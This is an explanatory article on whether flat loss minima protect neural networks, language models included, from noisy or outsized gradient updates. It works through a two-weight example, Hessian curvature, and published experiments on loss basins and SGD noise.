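# Flat loss minima and robustness to noisy or outsized gradient updates

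## Loss surfaces, curvature and the claim about flat minima

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the error on the training data is low and stays low when the weights shift a little. At a sharp minimum, the error is equally low, but a small shift raises it steeply. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Training computes each weight change from a small sample of the data, so the changes are noisy and occasionally far too large. Many people have since reasoned that these changes should also do little harm to a network in a flat region.

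### Training a network with two weights

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss on a training example measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and the training loss is the average over all the examples. When the data is fixed, the training loss is a function of the weights alone. The loss surface is the graph of this function, with one height for every setting of the weights.

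The gradient is the list of slopes of that surface, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To lower the loss, gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, subtracts the result from the weights, and repeats. Each subtraction is one update, or step.

Two weights are enough to show why flatness might matter. Take a network that multiplies its input x by w1 and the result by w2. With a single training example, input 1 and wanted output 1, half the squared error is

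L = ½(w1·w2 − 1)²

Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026) use exactly this loss in *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima*. It is a popular test case because researchers can analyse it fully by hand. The loss is zero wherever w1·w2 = 1, so the minima form a curve along the floor of a long valley, with a mirror image where both weights are negative. The points (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both lie on this floor, and at both the network computes the same function, returning its input unchanged.

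The slope with respect to w1 is (w1·w2 − 1)·w2, and with respect to w2 it is (w1·w2 − 1)·w1. Both have the error, w1·w2 − 1, as a factor, so both are zero on the valley floor.

To introduce noise, suppose there are two training examples with input 1, one with target output 0.9 and the other with 1.1. The average loss surface is the same as before but 0.005 higher everywhere, and its gradient at (1, 1) is still zero. But at that point the loss on the 1.1 example alone has a slope of −0.1 for each weight, and the loss on the 0.9 example has a slope of +0.1. Using every example at every step takes too much computation when the training set is large, so practitioners compute the gradient on a small random batch, called a minibatch. This method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient on all the data. Here, with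 one example per batch, the noise keeps the weights moving even when they start exactly at a minimum.

If someone mistypes one target output as 100, that example gives a slope of −99 for each weight at (1, 1), about a thousand times the ordinary noise. This is an outsized gradient, a batch or example gradient many times larger than is usual at that stage of training. Outsized gradients also occur in real runs. *CAST* (2026), a paper on limiting gradients in language-model training, counts a step as a spike if its gradient length exceeds twice the median of the preceding 100 steps. One run in the paper had 75 such spikes and a largest gradient length of 919, while another never went above 1 over the same 4,500 steps. *SPAM* (2025), on a related method, reports that gradients in smaller models also stay small for most of training and then become extremely large just when the loss jumps. Typing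 errors are not the only cause. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the open language model OLMo 2, reports many long repeated strings of text in the batches that produced spikes, though the same string could be harmless elsewhere in training.

### Curvature

The slope is zero all along the valley floor, so the gradient is the same at (1, 1) and (4, 0.25), but the curvature differs. For a function of one variable, curvature is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. For a function of many weights, these rates form a table called the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes.

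The eigenvectors of the Hessian are directions in which a small step changes the gradient only parallel to the step, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Starting from a minimum, a move of length r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr². This rise above the minimum is the excess loss. Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue, though researchers dispute whether that is the right measure. Another common choice is the trace, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. At a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative, the largest eigenvalue is at most the trace and at least the trace divided by the number of weights.

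For the two-weight loss, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are w2² and w1², and both off-diagonal entries are 2·w1·w2 − 1, which equals 1 on the valley floor. The determinant on the floor is therefore w1²·w2² − 1, which is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero. This is the curvature along the valley. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, so the other is w1² + w2², the curvature across the valley.

At (1, 1) this gives 2, and at (4, 0.25) it gives about 16. Shifting the weights by 0.1 straight across the valley raises the loss from zero to 0.011 at the first point and to 0.081 at the second. Gan (2026) points out in *Product-Stability* that sharpness has no upper limit for any loss that depends only on the product of the two weights, because increasing w1 and decreasing w2 in proportion sharpens the minimum without changing the network's function.

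Large networks have the same mix of steep and level directions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review measurements in which trained networks have a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero. For a pre-trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Caporali and colleagues estimate a largest eigenvalue of 1,475 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. So it means little to call a large model flat without naming a direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of models with around eight billion weights in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed the same up to some distance, then collapsed. When they searched for the worst direction instead, even the smallest move they tried destroyed every ability they tested. These results are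 for task scores, and the underlying loss changes more smoothly, but the gap between the random and the worst direction is very large.

### The argument, and the three claims in it

People usually state the argument as a single chain of claims. In *SGD*, a set of lecture slides for machine-learning students at Edinburgh, Sarkar writes that SGD is gradient descent plus noise, that the noise moves the weights out of sharp minima and into large flat basins, and that flat minima generalise better and are more stable. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls much the same chain the flat minima hypothesis. The idea also has practical uses. In differentially private training, engineers limit the size of each example's gradient and add noise to hide any one person's data, and *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) cites work suggesting that optimisers which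 favour flat minima can undo some of the harm this causes.

Taken apart, the argument contains three claims:

1. Flatness limits the damage an update does. For a move of a given length, the loss rises less where the curvature is low.
2. Training reaches flat regions. Of the many minima available, noisy training tends to settle at the flat ones.
3. Flat solutions do better on new data. Their generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training data and on new data, is smaller.

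The claim that updates do less damage at a flatter minimum follows almost directly from ½λr², provided that the moves being compared are equally long and small enough for the formula to hold. The direction of the move also matters. Huang and Deng report that SGD's path lines up preferentially with the few steep directions, so a test with random shifts can underestimate the damage from real updates. The formula does not depend on how the weights reached their current values.

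Training may not reach a flat minimum even when one exists. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) uses the two-weight loss (without the factor ½) and shows that gradient descent with extremely small steps never changes w1² − w2². Starting from (4, 0), it must finish near (4.01, 0.25), where the loss is zero and the curvature is 16. The flat minimum at (1, 1) also has zero loss, but training never goes near it, so any protection it offers doesn't help this network.

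In *The alignment property of SGD noise*, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) explain SGD's preference for flat minima by stability, because SGD does not stay at a minimum that is too sharp for its noise and step size. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) call the usual intuition about flatness "rather questionable". They solve a model in which SGD settles where gradients vary least between minibatches. This is the flattest minimum if the label noise is equally strong in every output, but otherwise SGD can end up at an arbitrarily sharp one.

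The two-weight network is also a counterexample to the claim about new data, at least in its bare form. The network gives the same output for every input at (1, 1) and (4, 0.25), so it does equally well on any new data at both points, even though their sharpness differs eightfold. The claim therefore needs a further assumption that connects curvature to new data. *ZENITH* (2026) makes a typical one, treating the loss on new data as the training surface shifted sideways by some distance r. The network then sits r away from the new minimum, and its extra loss is at most ½λr², where λ is the sharpness.

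This argument works only if the loss surface shifts about equally far at flat and sharp minima. Suppose the target output is 1 for the training data and 1.1 for the new data. The valley of the new loss then runs along w1·w2 = 1.1, which is about 0.069 from (1, 1) but only 0.025 from (4, 0.25). The formula gives an extra loss of about 0.005 at both points, because the valley moves less where it is steeper. The two effects needn't cancel this closely in large networks, and experiments are needed to determine whether flatness goes with good performance there.

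In some experiments, flatter minima have not led to better results on new data. In *Flatland* (2026), gradient descent reached better test accuracy when it avoided the flattest regions and went through slightly sharper valleys. Caporali and colleagues designed a step-size rule that seeks out flat minima and compared it with AdamW, a standard optimiser, over 400 steps of further training on GPT-2. Their rule brought the largest eigenvalue down to 27, against 486 for AdamW, but its loss on held-out text was slightly worse, at 3.28 against 3.18. The trial was small, with three runs per method.

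### What "robust" can mean

The word "robust" is similarly ambiguous. Calling training robust to a bad update may mean that the loss barely jumps, that the weights come back afterwards, or just that training does not diverge, meaning that the loss does not grow without bound. The claim about damage concerns only how much the loss jumps.

Whether the weights return to the valley floor also depends on the learning rate. Close to the floor, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature across the valley. If λ is greater than 2/η, the stability threshold, every step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.13 the threshold is 15.4, just below the curvature of 16 at the minimum (4, 0.25). If the weights are 0.001 from the floor there, the loss is under 0.00001, so by the first meaning hardly anything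 has happened. Yet the distance grows by about 9% a step, however small it is at the start, and the weights move away from the minimum.

Below the threshold, the weights return to the valley floor, but not necessarily to the same point. The curvature along the valley is zero, so no gradient pulls them back in that direction.

Raising the learning rate to 0.5 gives a worse result, because a run starting at (4, 0.3) then diverges. Its loss rises from 0.02 to about 0.98, then 44, then 9,200 in three steps. From a point on the diagonal with the same starting loss, near (1.095, 1.095), one step at the same learning rate reduces the loss to 0.0004.

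A large jump does not always end this way. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, starts the two-weight network near (1.6, 0.4) with a learning rate of 0.95. At the start, w1² + w2² is 2.74, above the stability threshold of 2.11. Within two steps the loss rises tenfold, from 0.064 to 0.66. The weights bounce between the valley's walls while drifting along it, and they settle at a flatter minimum than the one they started beside, with a curvature of 2.01. Training survives the jump, though the weights never return to where they had been.

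Engineers have to make this distinction while training large models. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the language model's developers let training continue through a narrow loss spike but rolled it back after a cluster of wide ones.

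## What a single outsized update does to the loss

The estimate ½λr² covers a move that starts exactly at a minimum and runs along one eigenvector of the Hessian. Real updates rarely do either. For the general case, let w stand for the list of all the weights, d for the change that one update makes to them, g for the gradient at w and H for the Hessian there. For small d,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

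The term g·d multiplies the change in each weight by the slope for that weight and adds up the results. On a surface with no curvature, it would be the whole change in loss. The term dᵀHd multiplies the two changes for every pair of weights by the Hessian entry for that pair and adds up the results. If dᵢ is the part of the move along eigenvector i, dᵀHd simplifies to the sum of all the λᵢdᵢ². If the move lies along a single eigenvector, the curvature term is ½λr² again.

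Suppose the update comes from a batch with a bad gradient b, so that d = −ηb. The loss then changes by about

−η g·b + ½η² bᵀHb

If the bad gradient b becomes a hundred times longer, the slope term grows a hundredfold and the curvature term ten-thousandfold, so curvature matters far more for outsized updates than for ordinary ones. The slope term can lower the loss when b partly agrees with the true gradient g. At a minimum, g is zero and only the curvature term remains.

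When b is the true gradient and lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the two terms combine to −η|g|²(1 − ηλ/2), so the loss rises only if λ is above the stability threshold 2/η. But a bad gradient can be long where the true gradient is short, and a single update then raises the loss even at a minimum where λ is far below 2/η.

### Random directions and the steepest direction

Consider a move of length r in a random direction, in a network with n weights. No eigenvector is favoured over another, so each gets an average share of r²/n of the squared length. The expected damage at a minimum is

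½ r² · trace(H)/n

whereas a move of the same length along the steepest eigenvector does damage of ½ r² λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The trace divided by n is the average curvature, so the comparison is between the average and the maximum.

In a large network, the steepest curvature can be far greater than the average. For example, if a network has a million weights and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest equal to 0.001, the trace is about 2,000 and the average curvature is about 0.002. The curvature in the steepest direction is then about 50,000 times the average. Curvature in random directions typically varies by only about 22% around the average, so someone could try thousands of them without coming close to a steep one.

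This effect is hard to see in the two-weight network because it has only two directions. Its average curvature is 1 at (1, 1) and about 8 at (4, 0.25), half the maximum in each case.

How much a real update raises the loss depends on how much of it lies in the steep directions. In the million-weight example, an update with 5% of its squared length in those directions raises the loss about 2,500 times as much as a random move of equal length.

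### One wrong label at two minima

The two-weight network shows the direction and size of a bad update. The loss is ½(w1·w2 − 1)² as before, and the learning rate is 0.05. One example among very many has the wrong target, 6 instead of 1, and training draws that example alone for one step. The damage is the resulting rise in the loss on the correct data.

At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the error on the bad example is −5, so the slope with respect to each weight is −5. The update adds 0.25 to each weight, which takes the network to (1.25, 1.25). The output is now 1.56 and the excess loss is 0.16.

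At (4, 0.25) the output and the error are the same, but the slopes are −1.25 for w1 and −20 for w2. The update moves the weights to (4.0625, 1.25), the output rises to 5.08, and the excess loss is 8.3, about 53 times as large.

The sharper minimum is only eight times as sharp. The rest of the difference comes from the gradient, which has length 5·√(w1² + w2²), or five times the square root of the sharpness λ. That is 7.1 at (1, 1) and 20 at (4, 0.25). Putting this length into the curvature term gives damage of ½·η²·25·λ², which grows with the square of the sharpness. One factor of λ comes from the curvature itself and the other from the longer step. Ginsburg describes the same effect in this network. For a given output, the slope with respect to a weight becomes very large when that weight is very small, and he concludes that training is more stable in flat areas.

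Whether the step is longer depends on the optimiser. Suppose the optimiser keeps the gradient's direction but always moves 0.354, the length of the plain step at (1, 1). The excess loss at (1, 1) is still 0.16, but at (4, 0.25) it falls from 8.3 to 1.0.

Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, gets a similar result by dividing a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. In the earlier example with targets of 0.9 and 1.1, the ordinary noise in the slope for one weight was 0.1 times the other weight. The bad example's slope is 5 times the other weight, so it is 50 times the usual size at both the flat minimum and the sharp one. With Adam's standard settings, the first encounter with the bad example therefore moves every weight by about 2.7 learning rates at either minimum. The other weight cancels out exactly only because the network is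 so simple.

| Step caused by the wrong label | Excess loss at (1, 1) | Excess loss at (4, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step, learning rate 0.05 | 0.16 | 8.3 |
| Same direction, length fixed at 0.354 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Both weights move by 0.25, as under Adam | 0.16 | 0.63 |

With steps of equal length, the flat minimum's only remaining advantage is its lower curvature. Adam narrows the gap further because it moves w1 and w2 equally, so the step no longer points straight up the valley wall. Calculations with plain gradient descent therefore overstate how much flatness protects most language models, whose developers use adaptive steps and usually clip long gradients.

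### Random and worst-case moves in language models

Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a model with billions of weights, but researchers can move the weights and see what happens. Chen, Dong and colleagues did this in a paper first circulated in 2025 as *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* and published at ICLR in 2026. They found a wide plateau in random directions and immediate collapse in the worst direction. They call the plateau a basin. Pre-training, the long first phase on general text, creates a basin for basic abilities. Fine-tuning, the shorter phase that follows, creates smaller basins inside it for particular skills such as mathematics, coding and safe behaviour.

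A few plotted directions are weak evidence about billions of others. Chen and colleagues also ran a hypothesis test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights. If, for example, 300 independently drawn directions all leave the score intact, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of all directions do. Such a test supports a claim about most directions, but it can't rule out rare bad ones, and the worst-case search had already found some of those.

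The basin's width is less certain than its existence. Chen and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.003 per weight in one part of the paper, 0.01 in another and 0.03 in the hypothesis test. But in their results, the coding score has fallen to zero by σ = 0.006. Noise of 0.03 would be far outside the basin for coding, so these values can't all describe one basin for every ability.

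For ordinary fine-tuning, the paper compares the distance the weights moved with a basin length of 250.99, and argues that harmless fine-tuning that stays inside the basin should preserve the model's earlier abilities. Fine-tuning on harmful material can move a model along nearly the worst directions, and its abilities then degrade quickly. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine whether an update is safe, because 250.99 is the length of a random displacement and is a fair limit only for updates that behave like random ones.

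Chen and colleagues also propose a way to enlarge the basin, an optimiser that trains under Gaussian weight noise. In effect it lowers the average loss over a cloud of points around the current weights instead of the loss at one point. The second-order formula shows what this favours. Noise has no preferred direction, so the slope term averages to zero, and the average loss over the cloud is about

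L(w) + ½σ² · trace(H)

The optimiser is therefore pushed towards regions with a low trace, which should widen the plateau for random moves. The effect on the steepest direction is less direct. A very low trace would cap the largest eigenvalue, but in the million-weight example half of the trace comes from the tiny eigenvalues, and an optimiser could remove that half while leaving the curvature at 100 in all ten steep directions.

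### What random noise can guarantee

The paper goes further and derives a guarantee for every direction, including the worst, from the model's behaviour under random noise. Take a score between 0 and 1, and let p be its average when Gaussian noise of size σ is added to each weight. After the weights move by any d, the noise-averaged score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |d|/σ)

where |d| is the length of the move, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

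The argument compares two noise clouds of the same shape, one centred on the old weights and one on the new. Their centres are |d| apart, so the clouds differ only along d. The average p determines what share of the old cloud lies on good weights, but not where those weights are. In the worst case, all the good weights lie on one side of a flat boundary and d points straight at the other side. The formula gives the share of the new cloud that is still on the good side.

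With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the numbers are small:

| Length of the move | Guaranteed noise-averaged score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues give a guaranteed radius of 0.01, which would suit noise of 0.01 per weight. With noise of 0.003 per weight, their result guarantees almost nothing at that radius. The guarantee also applies to the average over noisy copies of the model, so the unperturbed model could do better or worse.

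Seven billion independent random changes of about 0.003 each add up to a displacement of length 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 250. The model keeps its average score under random moves of this length, but the guarantee for an arbitrary move is nearly useless even at a length of 0.01.

These results are consistent because a random displacement spreads its length over all seven billion directions. Along any one direction chosen in advance, such as the steepest, it moves the weights by only about 0.003, and hardly ever by more than 0.01, so the experiment tested each direction only over that range. An update of length 1 along the steepest direction is 250 times shorter than the random displacement, but it moves the weights more than 300 times farther in that direction than the noise typically did.

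The formula assumes the worst arrangement consistent with p, so a real model might survive moves the guarantee does not cover. The worst-case search in the same paper suggests this caution is justified, since even the smallest move tested ruined the model. Whether training updates are closer to the random case or the worst case depends on the direction of the gradients.

### Why gradients lean towards steep directions

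With squared error, the gradient on one example is the error times the slope of the network's output with respect to the weights. Near a minimum where the errors are small, the Hessian is approximately an average of products of these slopes. The loss therefore rises steeply in directions where the outputs respond strongly to the weights, and a wrong label moves the weights in those same directions. In the two-weight network the directions match exactly, so every gradient on the valley floor points straight across the valley, whatever the label.

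The same tendency appears in larger networks. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that early in training the gradient moves into the few directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues. They suggested that learning might happen almost entirely there, and that a step using only that part of the gradient should lower the loss about as much as a full step. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) proves that, for data drawn from several Gaussian clusters, the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors and the directions in which individual gradients are largest both lie, up to a small error, in the space spanned by the cluster centres. The weights also move into this space and stay there.

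Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether learning happens in the steep directions. They trained three small networks: a fully connected one on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, a convolutional one on 5,000 small photographs, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. They defined the steep directions as the top ten eigenvectors for the image tasks and the top two for the sentences, one per class. They trained with ordinary SGD until the steep part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length, on a running average, then changed the update rule and recomputed the steep directions at every step.

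Keeping only the part of each update along steep directions of the loss stopped the training loss from falling, and over a long run the loss crept upwards. When that part was removed and only the small remainder was kept, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD. Both changes began when training accuracy was around 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so the result was not specific to the last stage of training.

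The cause was gradient noise. When Song and colleagues switched from minibatches to the full training set, at a low learning rate, the steep part of the gradient almost vanished. It came back as soon as they returned to minibatches. Smaller batches, or artificial noise of a larger size, made the gradient lean further towards the steep directions. The paths through weight space stayed close together all the while. (At learning rates high enough to reach the edge of stability, the full-batch gradient leans the same way without any noise, because the weights oscillate across the valley.)

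The paper gives a two-variable example with loss ½(1000x² + y²), a valley with steep walls in x and a gently sloping floor in y. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the weights are 0.01 from the valley floor and 0.5 from the minimum along it. But the slope is 10 in x and 0.5 in y, so the component across the valley makes up 99.9% of the gradient's length. Such a gradient mostly undoes the most recent noise. Progress comes from the y component, so keeping only the steep part of each update loses that progress.

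The steep part can do worse than waste effort. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove for quadratic losses that, when the steep and flat curvatures differ enough, there is a range of step sizes in which the steep part of the update raises the expected loss while the flat part lowers it. For a single direction with curvature λ, slope g and noise variance κ², the second-order formula gives the condition directly. The expected loss falls only if

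η < (2/λ) · g²/(g² + κ²)

Without noise, this limit is equivalent to the stability threshold. Noise lowers the limit by multiplying it by the fraction of the squared gradient norm that comes from the true gradient.

In the valley example, Song and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.0001 and two minibatches whose slopes in x differ from the average by +50 and −50 at that point. This learning rate exceeds the limit of about 0.00008 for the steep direction there, so the step is slightly too long. On average, the steep part of the step raises the loss by 0.003, while the flat part lowers it by 0.000025. The steep part can lower the loss when x is farther from the floor. Over many steps, its increases and decreases roughly cancel, while the small decreases along the floor accumulate.

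Song and colleagues did not inject any outsized gradients, and their networks were tiny by current standards, so their results are indirect evidence that outsized updates also tend to point along steep directions. There is a mechanism, though, because the gradient from a wrong label depends on the same slopes of the network's outputs that make a direction steep.

If the steep part of an update does most of the damage and none of the learning, deleting it would protect the network from the next bad step but make the loss surface around the network's current weights steeper. In the experiments, sharpness rose faster than under ordinary SGD when the steep part was removed, and fell when only the steep part was kept. Finding the steep directions at every step would also take extra computation.

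Common optimisers already reduce the steep part of an update to some extent. Song and colleagues trained the small transformer on full batches and measured how far each optimiser moved along the steep and flat parts of the gradient, divided by the size of each part. For plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, this rate is 0.01 in both. For Adam with momentum and a nominal rate of 0.001, it averaged 2.66 in the flat directions and 0.0004 in the steep ones over the first 1,000 steps. An Adam step may therefore be much closer to a random direction than the raw gradient is. The loss also fell faster with optimisers that had a higher rate in the flat directions. However, these measurements come from ordinary steps without minibatch noise, and a sudden gradient 50 times the usual size could behave differently.

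### Where the quadratic formula fails

Song and colleagues' result does not contradict the second-order formula, because their valley example is exactly quadratic and shows the same behaviour. One would expect steps along the steep part alone to lower the loss, since that part holds nearly all of the gradient and the curvature term should be minor at a small learning rate. But this reasoning leaves the gradient noise out of the curvature term, where even a small amount of noise adds a lot if λ is large.

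The formula fails when an update is long enough for the curvature to change along the way. In Chen and colleagues' basins, for example, a Hessian measured in the middle of the plateau does not show where the edge is. Those basins are measured by a score, which is coarser than the loss, but no single pair of slope and curvature produces a plateau with a cliff.

In the two-weight network the error is easy to calculate. Let B be the distance between the wrong target and the correct one, 5 in the example above. After one plain step from the valley floor, the output changes by exactly

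ηBλ + η²B²

and the excess loss is half the square of that. The second-order formula keeps only the first term. With the wrong target of 6 this hardly matters: the formula gives 0.125 at (1, 1), where the true figure is 0.16, and 8.1 at (4, 0.25), where it is 8.3.

Now let the wrong target be 100, so that ηB is 4.95. At (1, 1) the formula gives an excess loss of 49, but the true value is 592. At (4, 0.25) it gives about 3,160, and the true value is 5,409. The flat minimum is still better, but by a factor of 9 instead of 53.

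The second term, η²B², is the same everywhere on the valley floor, regardless of sharpness. It grows faster with B than the first term does, so the damage at the two minima becomes more similar as the label gets worse. This doesn't happen with a fixed step length, because the step doesn't depend on B.

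## What a steady stream of noisy updates does

Training can recover from a single bad update. Ordinary gradient noise displaces the weights at every step, so part of each displacement remains when the next one occurs. The loss therefore depends on both how far each step pushes the weights and how quickly they return toward the minimum. In a flat region they return slowly because the gradient is small.

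### One weight under constant noise

Take a single weight at distance x from its minimum, with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. The true gradient is hx. Each minibatch adds a random error ξ to it, with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the errors before it. One step with learning rate η changes x to

(1 − ηh)x − ηξ

Let V be the variance of x. Multiplying x by 1 − ηh multiplies its variance by (1 − ηh)², and the variances of independent quantities add, so the variance after the step is

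(1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²

In the long run the variance stops changing. Setting this expression equal to V gives

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

and the average excess loss, ½hV, is

ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) derives the same variance by writing x as a sum of all past errors, each multiplied by a power of 1 − ηh. Both formulas hold only for ηh below 2, the stability threshold at which the variance becomes infinite.

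The curvature h has little effect on the long-run excess loss when it is well below the threshold, because it enters only through the factor 2 − ηh, which is then close to 2. The table shows the excess loss for a weight that starts at the minimum, with η = 0.1 and σ = 1, where the threshold is 20. After t steps, the excess loss is a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)²ᵗ of its long-run value.

| Curvature h | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
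|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 19 | 0.095 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first noisy step adds one-tenth as much loss at h = 0.1 as at h = 1, as the single-update calculation suggests, but in the long run the two losses differ by about 5%. The flat direction loses most of its advantage because the effect of each step fades more slowly there. At h = 0.1, the loss from one noisy step falls by 2% per step, so the accumulated loss equals that of about 50 fresh steps, each adding 0.0005. At h = 1, it falls by 19% per step, so the accumulated loss equals that of about five fresh steps, each adding 0.005.

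At h = 19 the loss also fades by 19% per step, because each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum, at 0.9 times its previous distance. But each displacement now adds 0.095 to the loss. At h = 10, halfway to the threshold, the long-run excess loss is only 0.05.

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives a formula for the spread of any number of weights when training moves in discrete steps. Earlier theory treated training as continuous motion, and it gives an excess loss of ησ²/4 whatever the curvature, with no rise near the learning rate where training diverges. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the spread matched the stepwise formula at every learning rate up to divergence.

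They also covered momentum, a common addition to SGD in which each step adds a fixed fraction of the previous step. With a fraction of 0.9 and the same learning rate, their formula gives a long-run excess loss of about 0.25 at h = 0.1, 0.26 at h = 1 and 0.5 at h = 19. Momentum multiplies the loss by ten in the two flatter cases because later steps keep repeating part of each noisy displacement. It also raises the stability threshold from 20 to 38, which is why the loss at h = 19 is no worse than without momentum.

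All this assumes that the learning rate scales the noise along with the gradient. If each step instead adds noise of fixed variance ω² to the weight, whatever the learning rate, the formula in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives an excess loss of ω²/(2η(2 − ηh)). Curvature again hardly matters, but lowering the learning rate now increases the excess loss, because it shrinks the corrections without shrinking the noise.

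In a network with many weights, the excess losses from all directions add up, and if the noise is equal in every direction, the flat ones contribute most of the total because there are so many of them. The network from the previous section has ten curvatures of 100 and about a million of 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.01, the ten steep directions together contribute 0.05σ² in the long run, while the flat ones contribute about 2,500σ². The flat directions need around 100,000 steps to reach that level, and after 1,000 steps they contribute about 50σ².

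### When flatness does help

The weight settles in about 1/(ηh) steps, which is 100 steps at h = 0.1 and 10,000 at h = 0.001 (with η = 0.1). Until then, the excess loss after t steps is roughly ½tη²σ²h, which is proportional to the curvature h. Flatness therefore helps until the flat directions settle, which can take longer than the whole training run for the flattest directions of a large network.

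Flatness also helps over any number of steps if the noise is weaker in flat directions. Suppose σ² = ch for some constant c. The long-run variance is then ηc/(2 − ηh), nearly the same in every direction, and the long-run excess loss is about ηch/4. A direction ten times flatter therefore adds about a tenth as much excess loss.

The two-weight network behaves this way. With targets of 0.9 and 1.1, the gradient noise on the valley floor points straight across the valley, and its variance is 0.01·(w1² + w2²), or 0.01 times the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.05, if the weights stay close to the starting point, the long-run excess loss is about 0.00026 at (1, 1) and 0.0034 at (4, 0.25), a ratio of 13. If both points had the same noise, the ratio would be only 1.6.

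The result is different again for Adam. Liu and colleagues solved a simplified version without momentum, under noise that fades as the weights approach the minimum. The weights spread by the same amount in every direction, so the excess loss is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, and flatter minima have less of it even in the long run.

There are also ways for noise to make a flat direction less safe than its average curvature suggests. The curvature itself varies from one minibatch to the next, and Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, include this in the formula. If Γ is the variance of the curvature between batches, the long-run variance of the weight becomes

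V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh) − ηΓ)

and it is finite only if ηΓ is less than h(2 − ηh). For η = 0.1 and h = 0.1, the limit on Γ is 1.99, so the weight's spread grows without bound if the curvature has a standard deviation above about 1.4 between batches. A direction that is flat on average, but steep on a few batches, can fail this test.

Noise may also push the weights into steeper regions. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, studied a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Training there stays stable only if the learning rate times the average curvature over the places the weights visit is below 2. Stronger noise makes the weights visit steeper places. Other things being equal, the strongest noise that training survives is inversely proportional to the square root of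 the curvature at the flattest point, so if that curvature is four times lower, training survives noise twice as strong. This benefit of flatness concerns divergence and not the level of the loss.

### How real gradient noise varies with curvature

How much flatness helps in the long run therefore depends on the noise covariance, the matrix that records how much each component of the gradient error varies and how the components vary together. This matrix gives the variance of the noise along any direction, which one can compare with the curvature in that direction.

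For squared error, gradient noise is linked to curvature near a minimum because the gradients and the Hessian both depend on the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights. If the errors are unrelated to these slopes, the noise variance in any direction is the curvature in that direction times the average squared error, divided by the batch size. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves, for its own model of training, that the variance in every direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constants.

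Researchers often assume that the noise covariance is also proportional to the Hessian for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification and language modelling, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the usual justification fails because it requires the model's probabilities to match those of the data. Each training example has one fixed label, so the model would have to give that label a probability of exactly 1, which takes infinitely large weights. The constant of proportionality also can't stay the same when the loss is rescaled, because multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the Hessian by ten and the noise variance by a hundred.

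Zhang and colleagues derive that the noise covariance follows the average of the squared Hessians of single examples, whereas the ordinary Hessian is the average of those Hessians unsquared. Squaring gives more weight to the steep directions. Along the 1,000 steepest directions within single fully connected layers of trained networks, they found that the noise variance followed a power of the curvature very closely. The exponent was near 1 for squared error and as high as about 1.4 for cross-entropy, and they predict a value between 1 and 2 near a minimum. With an exponent of 1.4, a direction with a tenth of the curvature has about 1/25 of the noise variance.

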